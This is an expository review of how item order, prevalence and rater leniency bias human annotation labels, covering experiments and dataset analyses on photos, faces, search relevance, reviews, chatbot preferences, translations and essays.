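Prevalence, the share of items that belong to a category, also affects judgement. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people searching pictures for a target are much more likely to miss it when it is rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of pictures or fewer. Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. They mixed in short bursts in which targets were common and told people during those bursts whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

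People may miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before saying "yes", or because they stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation with an experiment on 60 people. Breaks might help an annotator whose mind has wandered, but would do less for one who demands too much evidence.

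Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found what looks like the opposite effect, with people broadening a category as examples of it became rarer. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. When that share later fell to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer shades blue.

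Feedback on whether answers were right seems to determine which effect occurs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Each person did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback draws attention to false alarms, so people become stricter. Without feedback, they suggest, people notice only that they keep saying "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more often.

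Annotators seldom find out whether a label was right, so a widening category is the more likely problem for them. If a batch starts with many hateful tweets and then becomes mostly harmless, annotators may begin to mark mild rudeness as hateful. Initial training with feedback could prevent this. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just finished the version with feedback kept their stricter standard and did not widen the category. Annotators who practise with feedback on a set containing few hateful tweets might likewise carry a strict standard into the real task.

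### What each mechanism predicts for labels

In the table below, a positive link means that a rater is more likely to label an item "hateful" after labelling the previous one "hateful", and a negative link means that the rater is less likely to do so. The predictions apply after an analyst has adjusted for rater leniency and item content. Prevalence effects build up over many items, so they may have little effect on the link between one label and the next.

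The last column suggests a way to separate mechanisms that predict the same sign. If two annotators label the same tweet differently, they reach the next tweet having seen the same item but given different answers. If their next labels also differ, the previous answer is the likely cause, unless one annotator is simply harsher than the other.

| Mechanism | Link between successive labels | How long it lasts | Previous item or previous answer |
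|---|---|---|---|
| Affective priming | Positive | Usually under a second | Item |
| Serial dependence | Positive, between similar items | About 12–20 seconds, or 3–5 items | Disputed |
| Assimilation through comparison | Positive | Not established | Either |
| Contrast | Negative | At least until the next item | Item |
| Gambler's fallacy | Negative, usually stronger after a run | At least until the next decision; asylum judges showed it from one day to the next | Answer |
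| Widening of a rare category, without feedback | Negative, over many labels | Hundreds of items | Recent mix of items or answers |
| Stricter standard for a rare category, with feedback | Positive, over many labels | Hundreds of items, and sometimes after feedback stops | Recent errors revealed by feedback |

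## Labelling experiments that vary the earlier items

Someone who labels many tweets in a row as hateful may be reacting to the earlier tweets or may just be a harsh annotator. To separate these explanations, researchers can randomly split annotators into two groups, show each group different items first, and then give everyone the same items. Because random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of harsh annotators in each group, any difference beyond chance in how the groups label the shared items must come from the earlier items. This design doesn't identify the mechanism, but the direction and duration of the difference can help narrow it down.

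### Labels for photographs

In *How One Microtask Affects Another* (2016), Newell and Ruths used this design on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw ten photographs, one at a time, and typed five descriptive labels for each. In the first experiment, one group began with five photographs of food, and another with five of dance, sport, music and other cultural activities. Everyone then labelled the same five photographs of meals from different parts of the world, without being told that a new part of the task had begun. Each group had 119 workers. Two more groups read about the study's funder, and the experiment had 476 workers in total.

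These labels have no single correct answer, so Newell and Ruths measured how far apart the two groups' labels were. Their measure was total variational distance:

distance = ½ × the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all possible responses x

Here p(x) is the probability that a worker in one group gives response x, and q(x) is the same probability for the other group. Suppose workers could give a photograph of a curry only one of three labels. After seeing food photographs, 20% choose "food", 50% "curry" and 30% "spicy". After seeing culture photographs, 50%, 40% and 10% do. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 30%. A distance of 0 means the groups give each response equally often, and 100% means they have no responses in common.

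Calculating the distance directly from word counts would exaggerate it, because most words in free-text labels are rare and two groups will use different rare words by chance. Newell and Ruths estimate that two samples of 1,000 words would typically seem about 65% apart even if both came from the same distribution.

They avoided this problem by training a simple classifier to guess, from a worker's labels, which photographs the worker had seen first. If the earlier photographs made no difference, it would be right about half the time. In the curry example, the best strategy is to guess "food first" for anyone who wrote "curry" or "spicy" and "culture first" for anyone who wrote "food". That is right for 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 65% overall. The best possible accuracy is always (1 + distance) / 2, and a real classifier can only match it or do worse, which gives a minimum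 for the distance:

distance ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

If the classifier is 65% accurate, the distance is at least 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30%. In the first experiment, the minimum distance was 51.3%, so the classifier was right for about 76% of workers. Newell and Ruths always tested the classifier on a worker whose labels it had not been trained on. They also split each group in half at random and found no significant difference between the halves.

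A fairly modest change in each label could produce a distance of 51.3%, because the classifier uses all of a worker's labels together and small shifts add up. The earlier photographs need not have changed half the labels. For example, if they raise the chance that any one label is a specific food word from 50% to 60%, and each label is independent of the others, the distance is 10% for one label, about 18% for a set of five and about 39% for a set of 25.

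The second experiment had 1,666 workers and used new photographs. One group began with pictures of food alone, and the other with pictures of table settings and kitchen objects without food. Both groups then labelled the same photographs, which contained food and these kinds of objects. The distance between the groups was smaller than in the first experiment, at least 30.6%.

Newell and Ruths also rotated the shared photographs through all five positions across workers, to separate the effect of position from that of the photograph. The distance was at least 28.1% for the first shared photograph and dropped sharply after that. It was still 12.4% for the fifth, where the classifier would have been right about 56% of the time. The earlier photographs therefore still made a detectable difference after workers had labelled four shared ones.

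Every group saw five similar photographs in a row before the shared ones. Newell and Ruths warn that two or three similar items, which often end up together in a shuffled batch, could have as much influence. That is a guess, because they never varied the number of similar photographs. If half the photographs in a shuffled batch showed food, only about one in 16 would follow five that all showed food or five that all showed something else.

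### Why workers wrote "food" less often

In the first experiment, workers who had just labelled five pictures of food used the word "food" less often for the first shared photograph than workers who had seen cultural activities, though one might expect the opposite. The difference was 56 uses, which is large for groups of 119. The food group used "spicy" 26 more times and "sauce" 17 more times. It also used "indian" more often, while the culture group used "india" and "festival" more often. In the second experiment, the food group used "food" 80 fewer times but "coffee", "cheese" and "apple" over 30 more times each.

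To check whether this was a general pattern, Newell and Ruths used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that pumpernickel is a kind of bread. Workers who had seen food first used up to 20% more distinct food words than the other group, and their food words were about 15% more specific. Yet in the first experiment, these workers used fewer food words in total.

Newell and Ruths suspect that labelling several pictures of food brings food vocabulary to mind, so a word such as "cheese" comes more easily, but also makes workers stop treating the presence of food as worth mentioning. They attribute the second effect to negative priming. That term fits poorly because it refers to an effect of ignoring something earlier, and these workers had been describing the food.

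A simpler explanation, which could explain only some of the results, is that workers choose labels that distinguish each picture from the ones before. After five pictures of food, "food" no longer does that. But workers who had begun with table settings went on to write "table" and "candle" much more often than the food group, so they kept naming the kinds of things they had already labelled.

Newell and Ruths also tested whether naming the study's funder would have a similar effect. In the first experiment, two groups began with food photographs, but one read that a fictitious nutrition foundation was funding the research and the other read that a fictitious cultural foundation was. The names made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, workers read a funder's name immediately before the shared photographs. This changed how often they used some words, but not enough for the classifier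 to distinguish the groups.

A stronger version worked. Workers read that the study was about the perception of "Food and Ingredients" or of "Objects and Tools", and then had to pick that purpose from a list. The distance between these groups was at least 36.1%, not significantly different from the 30.6% for earlier photographs.

This last comparison also gives the best evidence about the cause. These workers had not labelled any photographs before the shared ones, but those who read that the study was about food still wrote "food" 55 fewer times for the first one, and wrote "apple" and "cheese" more. The pattern can therefore occur without repeated pictures of food. Workers may treat the early photographs as a hint about what the organisers want, and someone who thinks a study is about kinds of food has good reason to write "cheese". If so, part of the effect comes from a sensible guess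 about the task, not from priming in the usual, unintentional sense. Newell and Ruths acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether this is the case.

All of these labels are correct, since a curry can be both "food" and "spicy". But if every annotator of a batch starts with the same food pictures, the general label becomes rarer for the pictures that follow, and adding annotators does not fix this.

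### Emotion in faces

Researchers can use ratings on a scale to test whether earlier items pull a judgement towards them or push it away. In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) tested whether a neutral face seems happier after happy faces. They point out that large emotion datasets often rely on very few annotators. Two people labelled 36,000 faces for one such dataset, so each saw an extremely long sequence.

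Labels from existing datasets might already contain order effects, so Shen and colleagues made their own images. They started with photographs of actors posing happiness, sadness, anger and no emotion, and used an image-generating model to create faces between the poses. This gave them faces of 64 people in seven steps from negative to positive. Mechanical Turk workers rated the faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Average ratings for the supposedly neutral faces ranged from 3.42 to 4.92.

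In the first of three experiments, 49 workers rated two sets of 40 faces. Each worker saw one set in a fixed order and the other in one of five shuffled orders. Agreement (kappa) was 0.250 for the fixed order and 0.219 for the shuffled ones, which is consistent with a shared order pushing everyone's ratings in the same direction. But Shen and colleagues report no significance test for the two kappas, and a second measure of disagreement showed no significant difference. This evidence does not fully support their conclusion that annotators agree more when they see the same order.

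In the second experiment, which used shuffled sequences, Shen and colleagues counted how many positive or negative faces in a row came just before each neutral face, and correlated this count with the neutral face's rating. They tested ten orderings, five for each of two sets of faces. The correlation was positive and significant in four orderings, ranging from 0.19 to 0.33. It was not significant in the other six, and was negative in three of those.

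Four of the ten results were significant, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance, but priming may not be the cause, because each ordering puts particular faces after particular runs. If a "neutral" face with a hint of a smile follows three happy faces, its high ratings will produce a positive correlation even if the happy faces influenced nobody. To address this problem, Shen and colleagues compared ratings of the same face across orderings, but with only 15 to 25 ratings per face they found nothing significant.

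The third experiment was a much better test. Some workers saw each neutral face after two, three or four positive faces, and others saw it after the same number of negative faces. The table gives the share of neutral faces whose labels shifted in each direction.

| Faces in the run | Rated higher after positive faces | Rated higher after negative faces | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
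| 3 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| 4 | 58% | 38% | 4% |

Ratings shifted towards the run for more faces than they shifted away from it, but longer runs did not clearly increase the difference. After Shen and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no single face had significantly different ratings in the two conditions. This is weak evidence against small effects, because with about ten ratings per condition, a test is likely to detect only a very large shift, of around 1.3 standard deviations, even before the correction.

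The smallest numbers of faces that fit the percentages are 42, 30 and 24. If those numbers are right, 53 comparisons in total went towards the run and 35 went away from it. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence is probably weaker than that suggests, because some faces appeared with more than one run length, so the comparisons were not all independent.

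Shen and colleagues also found that workers' ratings of neutral faces correlated slightly with their ratings of the previous face (0.06 to 0.13), but not significantly with the emotion the previous face was meant to show. They interpret the first correlation as affective priming, but rater leniency or serial dependence on the previous answer could also produce it. The timing does not obviously fit affective priming either, because the effect usually fades within a second in the laboratory, and workers took about five seconds per face (three to four minutes for 40 faces).

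A few faces showed the opposite effect at all three run lengths, with higher ratings after negative faces. Shen and colleagues suggest contrast as the cause, since a neutral face can look gloomy after three smiling ones. That is plausible, but they didn't predict which faces would behave this way.

Together, the three experiments are compatible with a small shift in labels towards earlier faces, and they make a strong, general contrast effect unlikely. They do not establish affective priming. An organiser could reasonably record the order in which annotators see faces, but would have no basis for adjusting existing emotion labels up or down.

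### Relevance of search results

Search engine developers pay assessors to judge whether pages are relevant to a query. An assessor may go through 200 pages for one query, so the order of the pages could matter a great deal. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) traces experiments on this back to 1988, when Michael Eisenberg and Carol Barry gave people 15 document descriptions in order of increasing or decreasing relevance. People avoided very high and very low scores at the start, apparently to save them for later documents, so the best documents were likely to get scores that were too low when they came first.

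In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues gave assessors 20 documents that were mostly good, middling or poor, then looked at how they scored the next 28. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same effect in language models, reports that assessors tended to score the later documents higher when the earlier ones had been poor. The paper calls this "threshold priming" because the early documents set a standard for the later ones, but the term used for tweets and faces is "contrast".

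Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, varied the order of documents and the share that were relevant. They gave each of six batches of 30 documents, on the same topic, to 20 workers. Either three or 15 of the 30 documents were relevant, and these came first, came last or were mixed in with the rest. Qarout and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it matched the label from trained assessors.

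Order made a significant difference only when three documents were relevant, and only to precision, the share of documents marked relevant that really are relevant. Precision was highest when the relevant documents came first and lowest when they came last. With that last order, workers marked many irrelevant documents as relevant and missed relevant ones.

Contrast could explain this, as could the gambler's fallacy or the widening of a rare category that Levari and colleagues found with blue dots. Training is a simpler possible explanation, since workers who start with the relevant documents learn what a relevant document looks like, while the others have to judge 27 documents without a good example.

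The evidence is also weak, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.007, against a threshold of 0.008) and comes from one topic with three relevant documents. Qarout and colleagues found no effect of order when half the documents were relevant, but an experiment with 20 workers per batch could easily miss a small effect.

Sakai and colleagues ran a far larger test, with 259,000 labels. Their 2022 paper replaces an earlier version in which a major bug made the results unreliable. Twenty-four students judged pages for 160 queries, and each page received eight labels. Four came from students who saw the pages in random order, and four from students who saw them in a prioritised order, starting with pages that many search systems had ranked highly. The students did not know there were two kinds of list.

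Order made almost no difference to agreement, with an alpha of 0.433 for random lists and 0.423 for prioritised ones. The overall shares of relevant and irrelevant labels were also similar, so an organiser who checked only these figures would have concluded that order was harmless.

The kind of list did matter when Sakai and colleagues used the labels to rank 36 search systems. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of systems swap places. On a standard measure of search quality, the average tau was 0.892 between two sets of labels from random lists, 0.917 between two sets from prioritised lists, and 0.842 between a random set and a prioritised one. A random set and a prioritised set therefore produced opposite orders for about 50 of the 630 pairs of systems, compared with about 34 for two random sets and 26 for two prioritised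 sets.

The pages were the same under both orders, so real differences in relevance can't explain the gap. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the prioritised order leads assessors to favour pages that many systems rank highly, which are also the pages they see first. Such a bias would be a systematic error. The gap was statistically significant on three of the four quality measures, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because they treat 28 comparisons from eight sets of labels as independent.

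Priming may not be the cause. Students might notice that the best pages tend to be near the top and give early pages the benefit of the doubt. Contrast could also lower the scores of later pages, since they follow better ones. Tiredness could have a similar effect by making students less willing to look for relevant passages towards the end of a long list. In separate studies, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin found that an assessor's consistency varies over time.

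In a follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 queries themselves and judged the results alongside hired assessors. They found that the hired assessors' motivation and training may matter more than the order of the pages. When they rechecked pages that they had rejected but hired assessors had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant. Even the person who wrote a query can misjudge its results, so an experiment that counts every departure from an expert's label as an error, as Qarout and colleagues' did, will treat some correct answers as mistakes.

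### Product reviews

*Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports 17 experiments with 1,640 participants, who rated how positive product reviews were on a scale from 1 to 5 and could not go back to change a score. For the main set of 20 food reviews, 180 people rated the reviews in random orders, and the researchers treated each review's average score as the correct one. Other groups began with the two most negative reviews or the three most positive ones.

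Starting with positive reviews led to lower average scores, and starting with negative reviews led to higher ones. Average scores were almost identical on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Toker and colleagues call the order effect anchoring, but the scores moved away from the starting point, so contrast is a better description. Hedging, as in Eisenberg and Barry's experiment, may also contribute. Someone who gives a glowing first review a 4, in case a better one follows, lowers the average and cannot correct the score later.

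Lack of practice also affects the early scores. When the reviews were in random order, the average error was 19% higher for the first five than for the last five. Comparing groups with the same amount of practice can show whether the choice of opening reviews matters too. Toker and colleagues had some people rate three specially chosen reviews before the 15 that counted, and others rate three random ones. The average error, beyond the minimum that whole-number scores allow, was 0.47 points after the chosen reviews, 0.54 after the random ones, and 0.58 for people who rated only the 15.

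Both groups with extra reviews had equal practice, so the difference between 0.47 and 0.54 must come from which reviews they saw. A balanced start isn't guaranteed to help, though, and some random openings led to larger errors than openings with only very positive or very negative reviews.

### Choosing between chatbot responses

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same message, and a model learns from their choices to predict which responses people like. The first response can influence how annotators judge the second, and they have to hear spoken responses one after the other because they can't listen to both at once.

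Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested this with 100 conversations between people and chatbots. They randomly assigned participants to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. Both groups received the two responses one after the other and rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. The researchers varied which response came first. After they excluded people who failed an attention check, 94 participants remained, most of whom rated 20 pairs.

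Participants rated the second response an estimated 2.6 points higher, and the effect did not differ significantly between text and audio. Broukhim and colleagues attribute it to recency, an advantage for the response seen or heard last. Simple contrast is a less likely explanation because it would raise ratings of the second response after a bad first one and lower them after a good one, and these shifts would tend to cancel out on average.

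An advantage of 2.6 points is small compared with the rating differences behind most preferences. When participants chose a winner, their two ratings typically differed by 34 points for text and 20 for audio. When they declared a tie, the ratings differed by only three or four points on average. Order could therefore change the result of a close comparison but would usually not reverse a clear preference.

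The size of the effect is also uncertain. In analyses of smaller sets of 30 conversations, the estimates ranged from about 5 points in favour of the second response, for text, to 1.6 points in favour of the first, for a version in which participants heard the preceding conversation in two different voices.

If half the annotators see each response first, the advantage of being shown second largely cancels out in the average, though not for a pair with only one annotator. If a developer always put a new model's response second, the new model would gain an advantage across the whole dataset.

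Ratings did not drift over the 20 pairs, even though participants got faster. This suggests that neither tiredness nor practice changed the average score much during sessions of about 27 minutes for text and 47 for audio. One pair could still influence the next, because a good pair might lower the next ratings and a bad pair might raise them, so the effects could cancel out. Such a shift would affect scores more than choices. If two excellent responses make both responses in the next pair look five points worse, the annotator will still prefer the same one, but a model trained on the scores will learn to rate both too low.

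## Label sequences in existing datasets

Few labelling projects deliberately vary which items come before others, but many record the order in which annotators worked. Researchers can use these records to look for sequence effects in finished datasets, which are often far larger than experimental ones and come from ordinary labelling work. However, neighbouring labels can resemble each other even when the earlier item had no influence on the later label.

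### Predicting a label from the previous one

The usual method is regression, which estimates how strongly several factors predict an outcome. Mathur and colleagues used this equation:

label = b0 + b1 × previous label + b2 × true label + random error

The previous label is the one the same annotator gave the preceding item, and the true label normally comes from an expert. The number b1 measures the link between neighbouring labels.

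Suppose annotators score tweets for hatefulness from 0 to 100, and the regression gives b0 = 10, b1 = 0.1 and b2 = 0.8. A tweet with a true score of 50 then gets an average score of 10 + 2 + 40 = 52 if the annotator gave the previous tweet 20, and 10 + 9 + 40 = 59 if the annotator gave it 90. A positive b1 therefore means scores move towards the previous one. If b1 were −0.1, the tweet would score 7 points lower after the 90 than after the 20. If the previous label made no difference, b1 would be 0.

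The equation includes the true label because neighbouring items may really be alike. When several abusive replies from one argument sit next to each other in a batch, even a perfect annotator will mark them all as hateful. Including the true label prevents these correct labels from counting as evidence of a sequence effect.

Rater leniency needs a separate adjustment, because the true label doesn't account for it. If the items are in random order and nobody is influenced by earlier ones, a regression that pools all annotators will still give:

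b1 = variance due to annotators' habits / total variance in scores

If habits account for a tenth of the variance, b1 will be 0.1, as in the tweet example. An analyst can prevent this by subtracting each annotator's average score first or adding that average to the equation.

### Entailment, event order and translation

Mathur and colleagues applied the method to two yes-or-no tasks from a 2008 collection of crowdsourced labels: whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether one event came before another. To account for each worker's leniency, they added the share of "true" answers the worker gave to all the other items.

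Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, b1 was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event order. In a logistic regression, these values mean that if a worker had a 50% chance of marking an item "true" after a "false" answer, the chance after a "true" answer would be about 46% in the entailment task and 36% in the event task. With every worker included, neither link was statistically significant. Mathur and colleagues suspect that workers who gave the same answer throughout had hidden the effect, which appeared when they removed only those workers.

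They attribute the negative links to contrast or the gambler's fallacy. Contrast seems the less likely explanation for event order because it affects judgments of degree, and it is hard to see how one event clearly coming first would make another seem to come later. Either explanation could apply to entailment, since a sentence can follow more or less obviously from another.

The evidence is weaker than the number of labels suggests, because all ten workers on a HIT saw the items in the same order. For example, an item whose correct answer is "true" might fool most people into answering "false". If it follows an easy "true" item, most of the ten workers will answer "true" and then "false", which will look like a negative link between consecutive labels. The expert label can't correct for this because it doesn't record how tricky the item is. A significance test that treats the ten workers'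 answers as independent observations will therefore overstate the evidence.

Mathur and colleagues found little evidence of a sequence effect in a third dataset, in which workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were. The links between successive ratings of a single emotion were not significant. When they combined all the ratings, b1 was −0.03, but this came from workers whose ratings correlated poorly with the experts'. Six other ratings separated each rating of an emotion from the next rating of that emotion, which may have weakened any effect. The dataset also had only 1,000 ratings per emotion.

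Translation scores showed the opposite pattern. Workers scored translations on a 100-point slider. Each HIT of 100 items contained hidden checks, such as deliberately damaged translations and repeats of earlier ones. Mathur and colleagues converted each worker's scores to standard deviations from that worker's average, which removes stable differences in leniency between workers. The table gives b1 for workers who did well on the checks, workers who did moderately well, and workers whose work the organisers rejected.

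| Workers | Whole HIT | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

When a good worker's previous score was one standard deviation higher, their current score tended to be only 0.03 standard deviations higher. The link was over six times as strong for rejected workers, but carelessness may explain much of that. Rejected workers' scores were only weakly related to translation quality, and someone who barely moves the slider between items will give similar consecutive scores without paying attention to the translations.

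The 0.030 figure may be too low. This dataset had no expert scores, so Mathur and colleagues used the average score from at least 15 good workers as the true score. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order. If an excellent translation led everyone to score the next one too highly, the average would include that error, and the regression would count it as part of the true score. The regression can then detect only the influence of how far a worker's score for the previous translation differed from the group's average.

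Mathur and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't have this problem. Translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one, and the gap was still 0.12 when they averaged the scores of 15 workers. But the dataset had only 12 HITs, and so fewer than 1,200 pairs of neighbouring items, however many people scored them. Some of the translations that followed good ones may simply have been better, in which case the comparison overstates the effect.

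In the table, the link fades over the HIT for good and moderate workers. This is evidence against fatigue, which should increase towards the end. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers are still learning to use the scale at the start and rely less on the previous score as they gain experience. Settling into the scale could also create the link by itself. A worker who starts out generous and then becomes stricter will give early scores above their own average, and these will resemble one another even if no translation affects the next. Comparing scores several places apart would help tell these explanations apart, because the influence of the previous translation should be strongest between immediate neighbours, while a gradual change in strictness should link more distant scores almost as closely.

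Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could exploit even a small link to lower a translation system's score, by always placing its output after a bad translation. When the order is random, they expect each system's average score to be fair, but the scores for individual translations remain biased.

### Tweets later in a batch

Some changes build up too gradually to show clearly in a comparison of neighbouring labels. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked at each tweet's position in its batch. It used data from *Annotation Sensitivity*, in which 908 American annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The 3,000 tweets were in batches of 50, and 15 people labelled each batch.

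The annotators used five screen layouts, and three people labelled each batch in each layout. In one layout, the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on the same screen. In two others, they appeared on successive screens, with hate speech first in one and offensive language first in the other. In the remaining two, annotators judged all 50 tweets for one label and then went through them again for the other.

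The hateful and offensive labels both became less common as the batch went on. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be marked hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be marked offensive. The layout made a bigger difference. At the start of a batch, the estimated share of hateful labels ranged from 27.7% with both questions on one screen to 35.0% when annotators judged all the tweets for offensive language first.

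Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause. A tired or bored annotator may choose "no" instead of looking for reasons to mark a tweet. Contrast with the previous tweet would not easily explain a steady fall, because the tweets were in random order, so the tenth should follow the same mixture as the fortieth. The fall also did not vary across the layouts as context effects would predict. It was significant in only five of the ten combinations of layout and label.

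The layouts with two rounds provide some further support for fatigue. Beck and colleagues' estimates imply that annotators marked an average of 33.4% of tweets as hateful when they judged hatefulness in the first round and 32.0% when they judged it in the second. For offensive language, the figures were 58.8% and 54.4%. These comparisons involve the same tweets, so differences between early and late tweets can't explain the drops. But judging 50 tweets for hate speech first may also change what someone counts as offensive.

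Growing tolerance could produce the same decline as fatigue. More than half the labels in this dataset were "offensive", so by the end of a batch a typical annotator had seen over 25 tweets they found offensive. A mild insult may no longer have stood out. This would be a context effect that accumulates over many tweets. Accuracy might help distinguish the two explanations, since tired annotators should become less consistent, while more tolerant ones might apply their new standard quite reliably.

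The decline may also be partly due to chance. All 15 annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position. If slightly more hateful tweets happened to come early, the labels would show a decline even with perfect annotators. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of the randomisation could have caused the result. Their margins of error match those calculated by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but the 15 labels for each tweet are not independent. If annotators always agreed, there would in effect be only about 3,000 labels, the margins would be nearly four times as wide, and neither decline would be significant. Annotators often disagree, so the true uncertainty lies between these extremes.

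### Emotion in speech

That problem doesn't arise when each annotator labels the items in a different order. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025), in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, analysed 890,851 annotations of English podcast clips and 147,949 of Mandarin ones. At least five people rated each English clip from 1 to 7 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong), and named its main emotion. The clips lasted 3 to 11 seconds.

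For each rating, Martinez-Lucas and colleagues looked at the ratings the same annotator had given in the previous two minutes, if there were at least three. They called this window "high" if it contained only 6s and 7s, "low" if only 1s and 2s, and "neutral" if only 3s, 4s and 5s. They then compared the current rating with the other annotators' average for the same clip. For example, if one annotator rated a clip 2 for valence and the others averaged 5, the difference was −3.

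Annotators rated a clip higher than other people did when their own recent ratings were high, lower when those ratings were low, and about the same when they were neutral. This happened in both languages and on all three scales. After an annotator had given valence ratings of 1, 1 and 2, their next rating averaged 0.69 points below the other annotators' ratings. Labels for named emotions followed a similar pattern. When an annotator's recent labels were all "happy", the next one was "happy" 80% of the time in the English corpus, more often than among other people who labelled the same clips.

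Martinez-Lucas and colleagues conclude that affective priming clearly occurs in both corpora. Their analysis does not justify this, because it doesn't rule out rater leniency. Comparing a rating with other people's ratings of the same clip controls for differences between clips but not between annotators, and the paper reports no adjustment for each annotator's average.

Choosing runs of extreme ratings makes the problem worse. In a hypothetical example, 90% of annotators give a 6 or 7 to 20% of clips. The other 10% are more generous, giving a 6 or 7 to 60% of clips and scoring one point higher on average. Everyone rates the same number of clips, and earlier clips don't influence anyone's ratings. An ordinary annotator has a 0.8% chance of giving three high ratings in a row (0.2³), while a generous one has a 21.6% chance (0.6³). The generous annotators therefore produce 75% of these runs.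 They also score the next clip generously, so the average rating after a run is about 0.65 points above other people's ratings. That is close to the 0.69-point difference in the real data, although real annotators' habits may differ by less.

Leniency and priming could also each produce the finer patterns in the results, so these patterns don't favour either explanation. The differences were larger after three ratings of 7 than after a 7 followed by two 1s, as expected under leniency if consistent ratings reflect an annotator's habit. The average difference was close to zero at the start of a session, when generous and harsh annotators are mixed in their usual proportions. The differences were also generally larger when the clip was very unlike the window. A generous annotator can rate a gloomy clip well above other annotators' ratings but cannot go above 7 on a clip that everyone finds cheerful.

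Martinez-Lucas and colleagues examined 177 individual annotators who had at least five ratings after a high or low window, and found that most showed similar differences after the same kind of window. But people with many high windows are likely to be generous raters anyway. Comparing each person's ratings after high windows with their own ratings after low or neutral windows would be more informative.

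Another solution would be to classify the earlier clips by other people's ratings, which an annotator's own generosity cannot affect. If other people's ratings of the previous clip still predicted the annotator's next rating, the clip itself would be the more likely cause. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with faces, only the worker's own previous rating was significantly linked to the next one, as would be expected if some workers were more lenient than others.

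A test based on the earlier clips' ratings would need to allow for similarities between neighbouring clips, as the existing analysis does by comparing annotators' ratings with other people's. Among English clips that followed a high window for arousal, 68% had an average rating of 5 or more from the other annotators, compared with 31% of those that followed a neutral window. In a fully random order, these shares should be about equal. Each annotator's clips were drawn at random from a pool, but the clips in a pool may have been alike.

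Extreme windows were also rare. For valence, the English corpus had 3,492 ratings after high windows and 616 after low ones, and the Mandarin corpus had 38 and 83. Even if priming caused the entire effect, the effect would apply to a small part of each corpus. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues estimate that most English clips have little bias.

### Essay scores with leniency removed

Exam marking provides a better-controlled example of a positive link. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), Zhao, Andersson and colleagues analysed 146,727 scores that 88 experienced raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each one out of 20.

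Zhao and colleagues used a model with separate terms for the essay and the rater:

score = predicted score + essay effect + rater effect + random error

The essay effect is how much better or worse an essay is than predicted, and the rater effect is how generous or severe the rater is in general. The prediction used the student's scores on other parts of the exam and the share of high scores (16 or more) among the rater's previous nine. Each rater gave almost 1,700 scores on average, so the model had plenty of data to estimate each rater's severity.

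Assimilation remained after these adjustments. Raters gave higher scores when more of their recent scores had been high, though this effect was weaker among more experienced raters. Stable leniency therefore does not explain all positive links, but it may account for much of the result in the speech corpora.

A change in severity over the five days of marking could still contribute. The model gives each rater a single level of severity, so a rater who was strict on the first morning and relaxed by the third would give similar scores to essays marked close together. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier research on professional raters in which the link between scores was weaker when more time passed between essays. A fixed habit would not easily explain this, but a fading influence from the previous essay and a gradual change in severity would both predict it.

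Early experiments on essay marking had instead found a contrast effect, in which a mediocre essay scored higher after poor essays than after good ones. Those experiments mostly used untrained raters who marked only a few essays. One proposed reason for the difference is that professionals who mark hundreds may work more automatically. If so, short labelling experiments may not predict even the direction of the effect in a large project.

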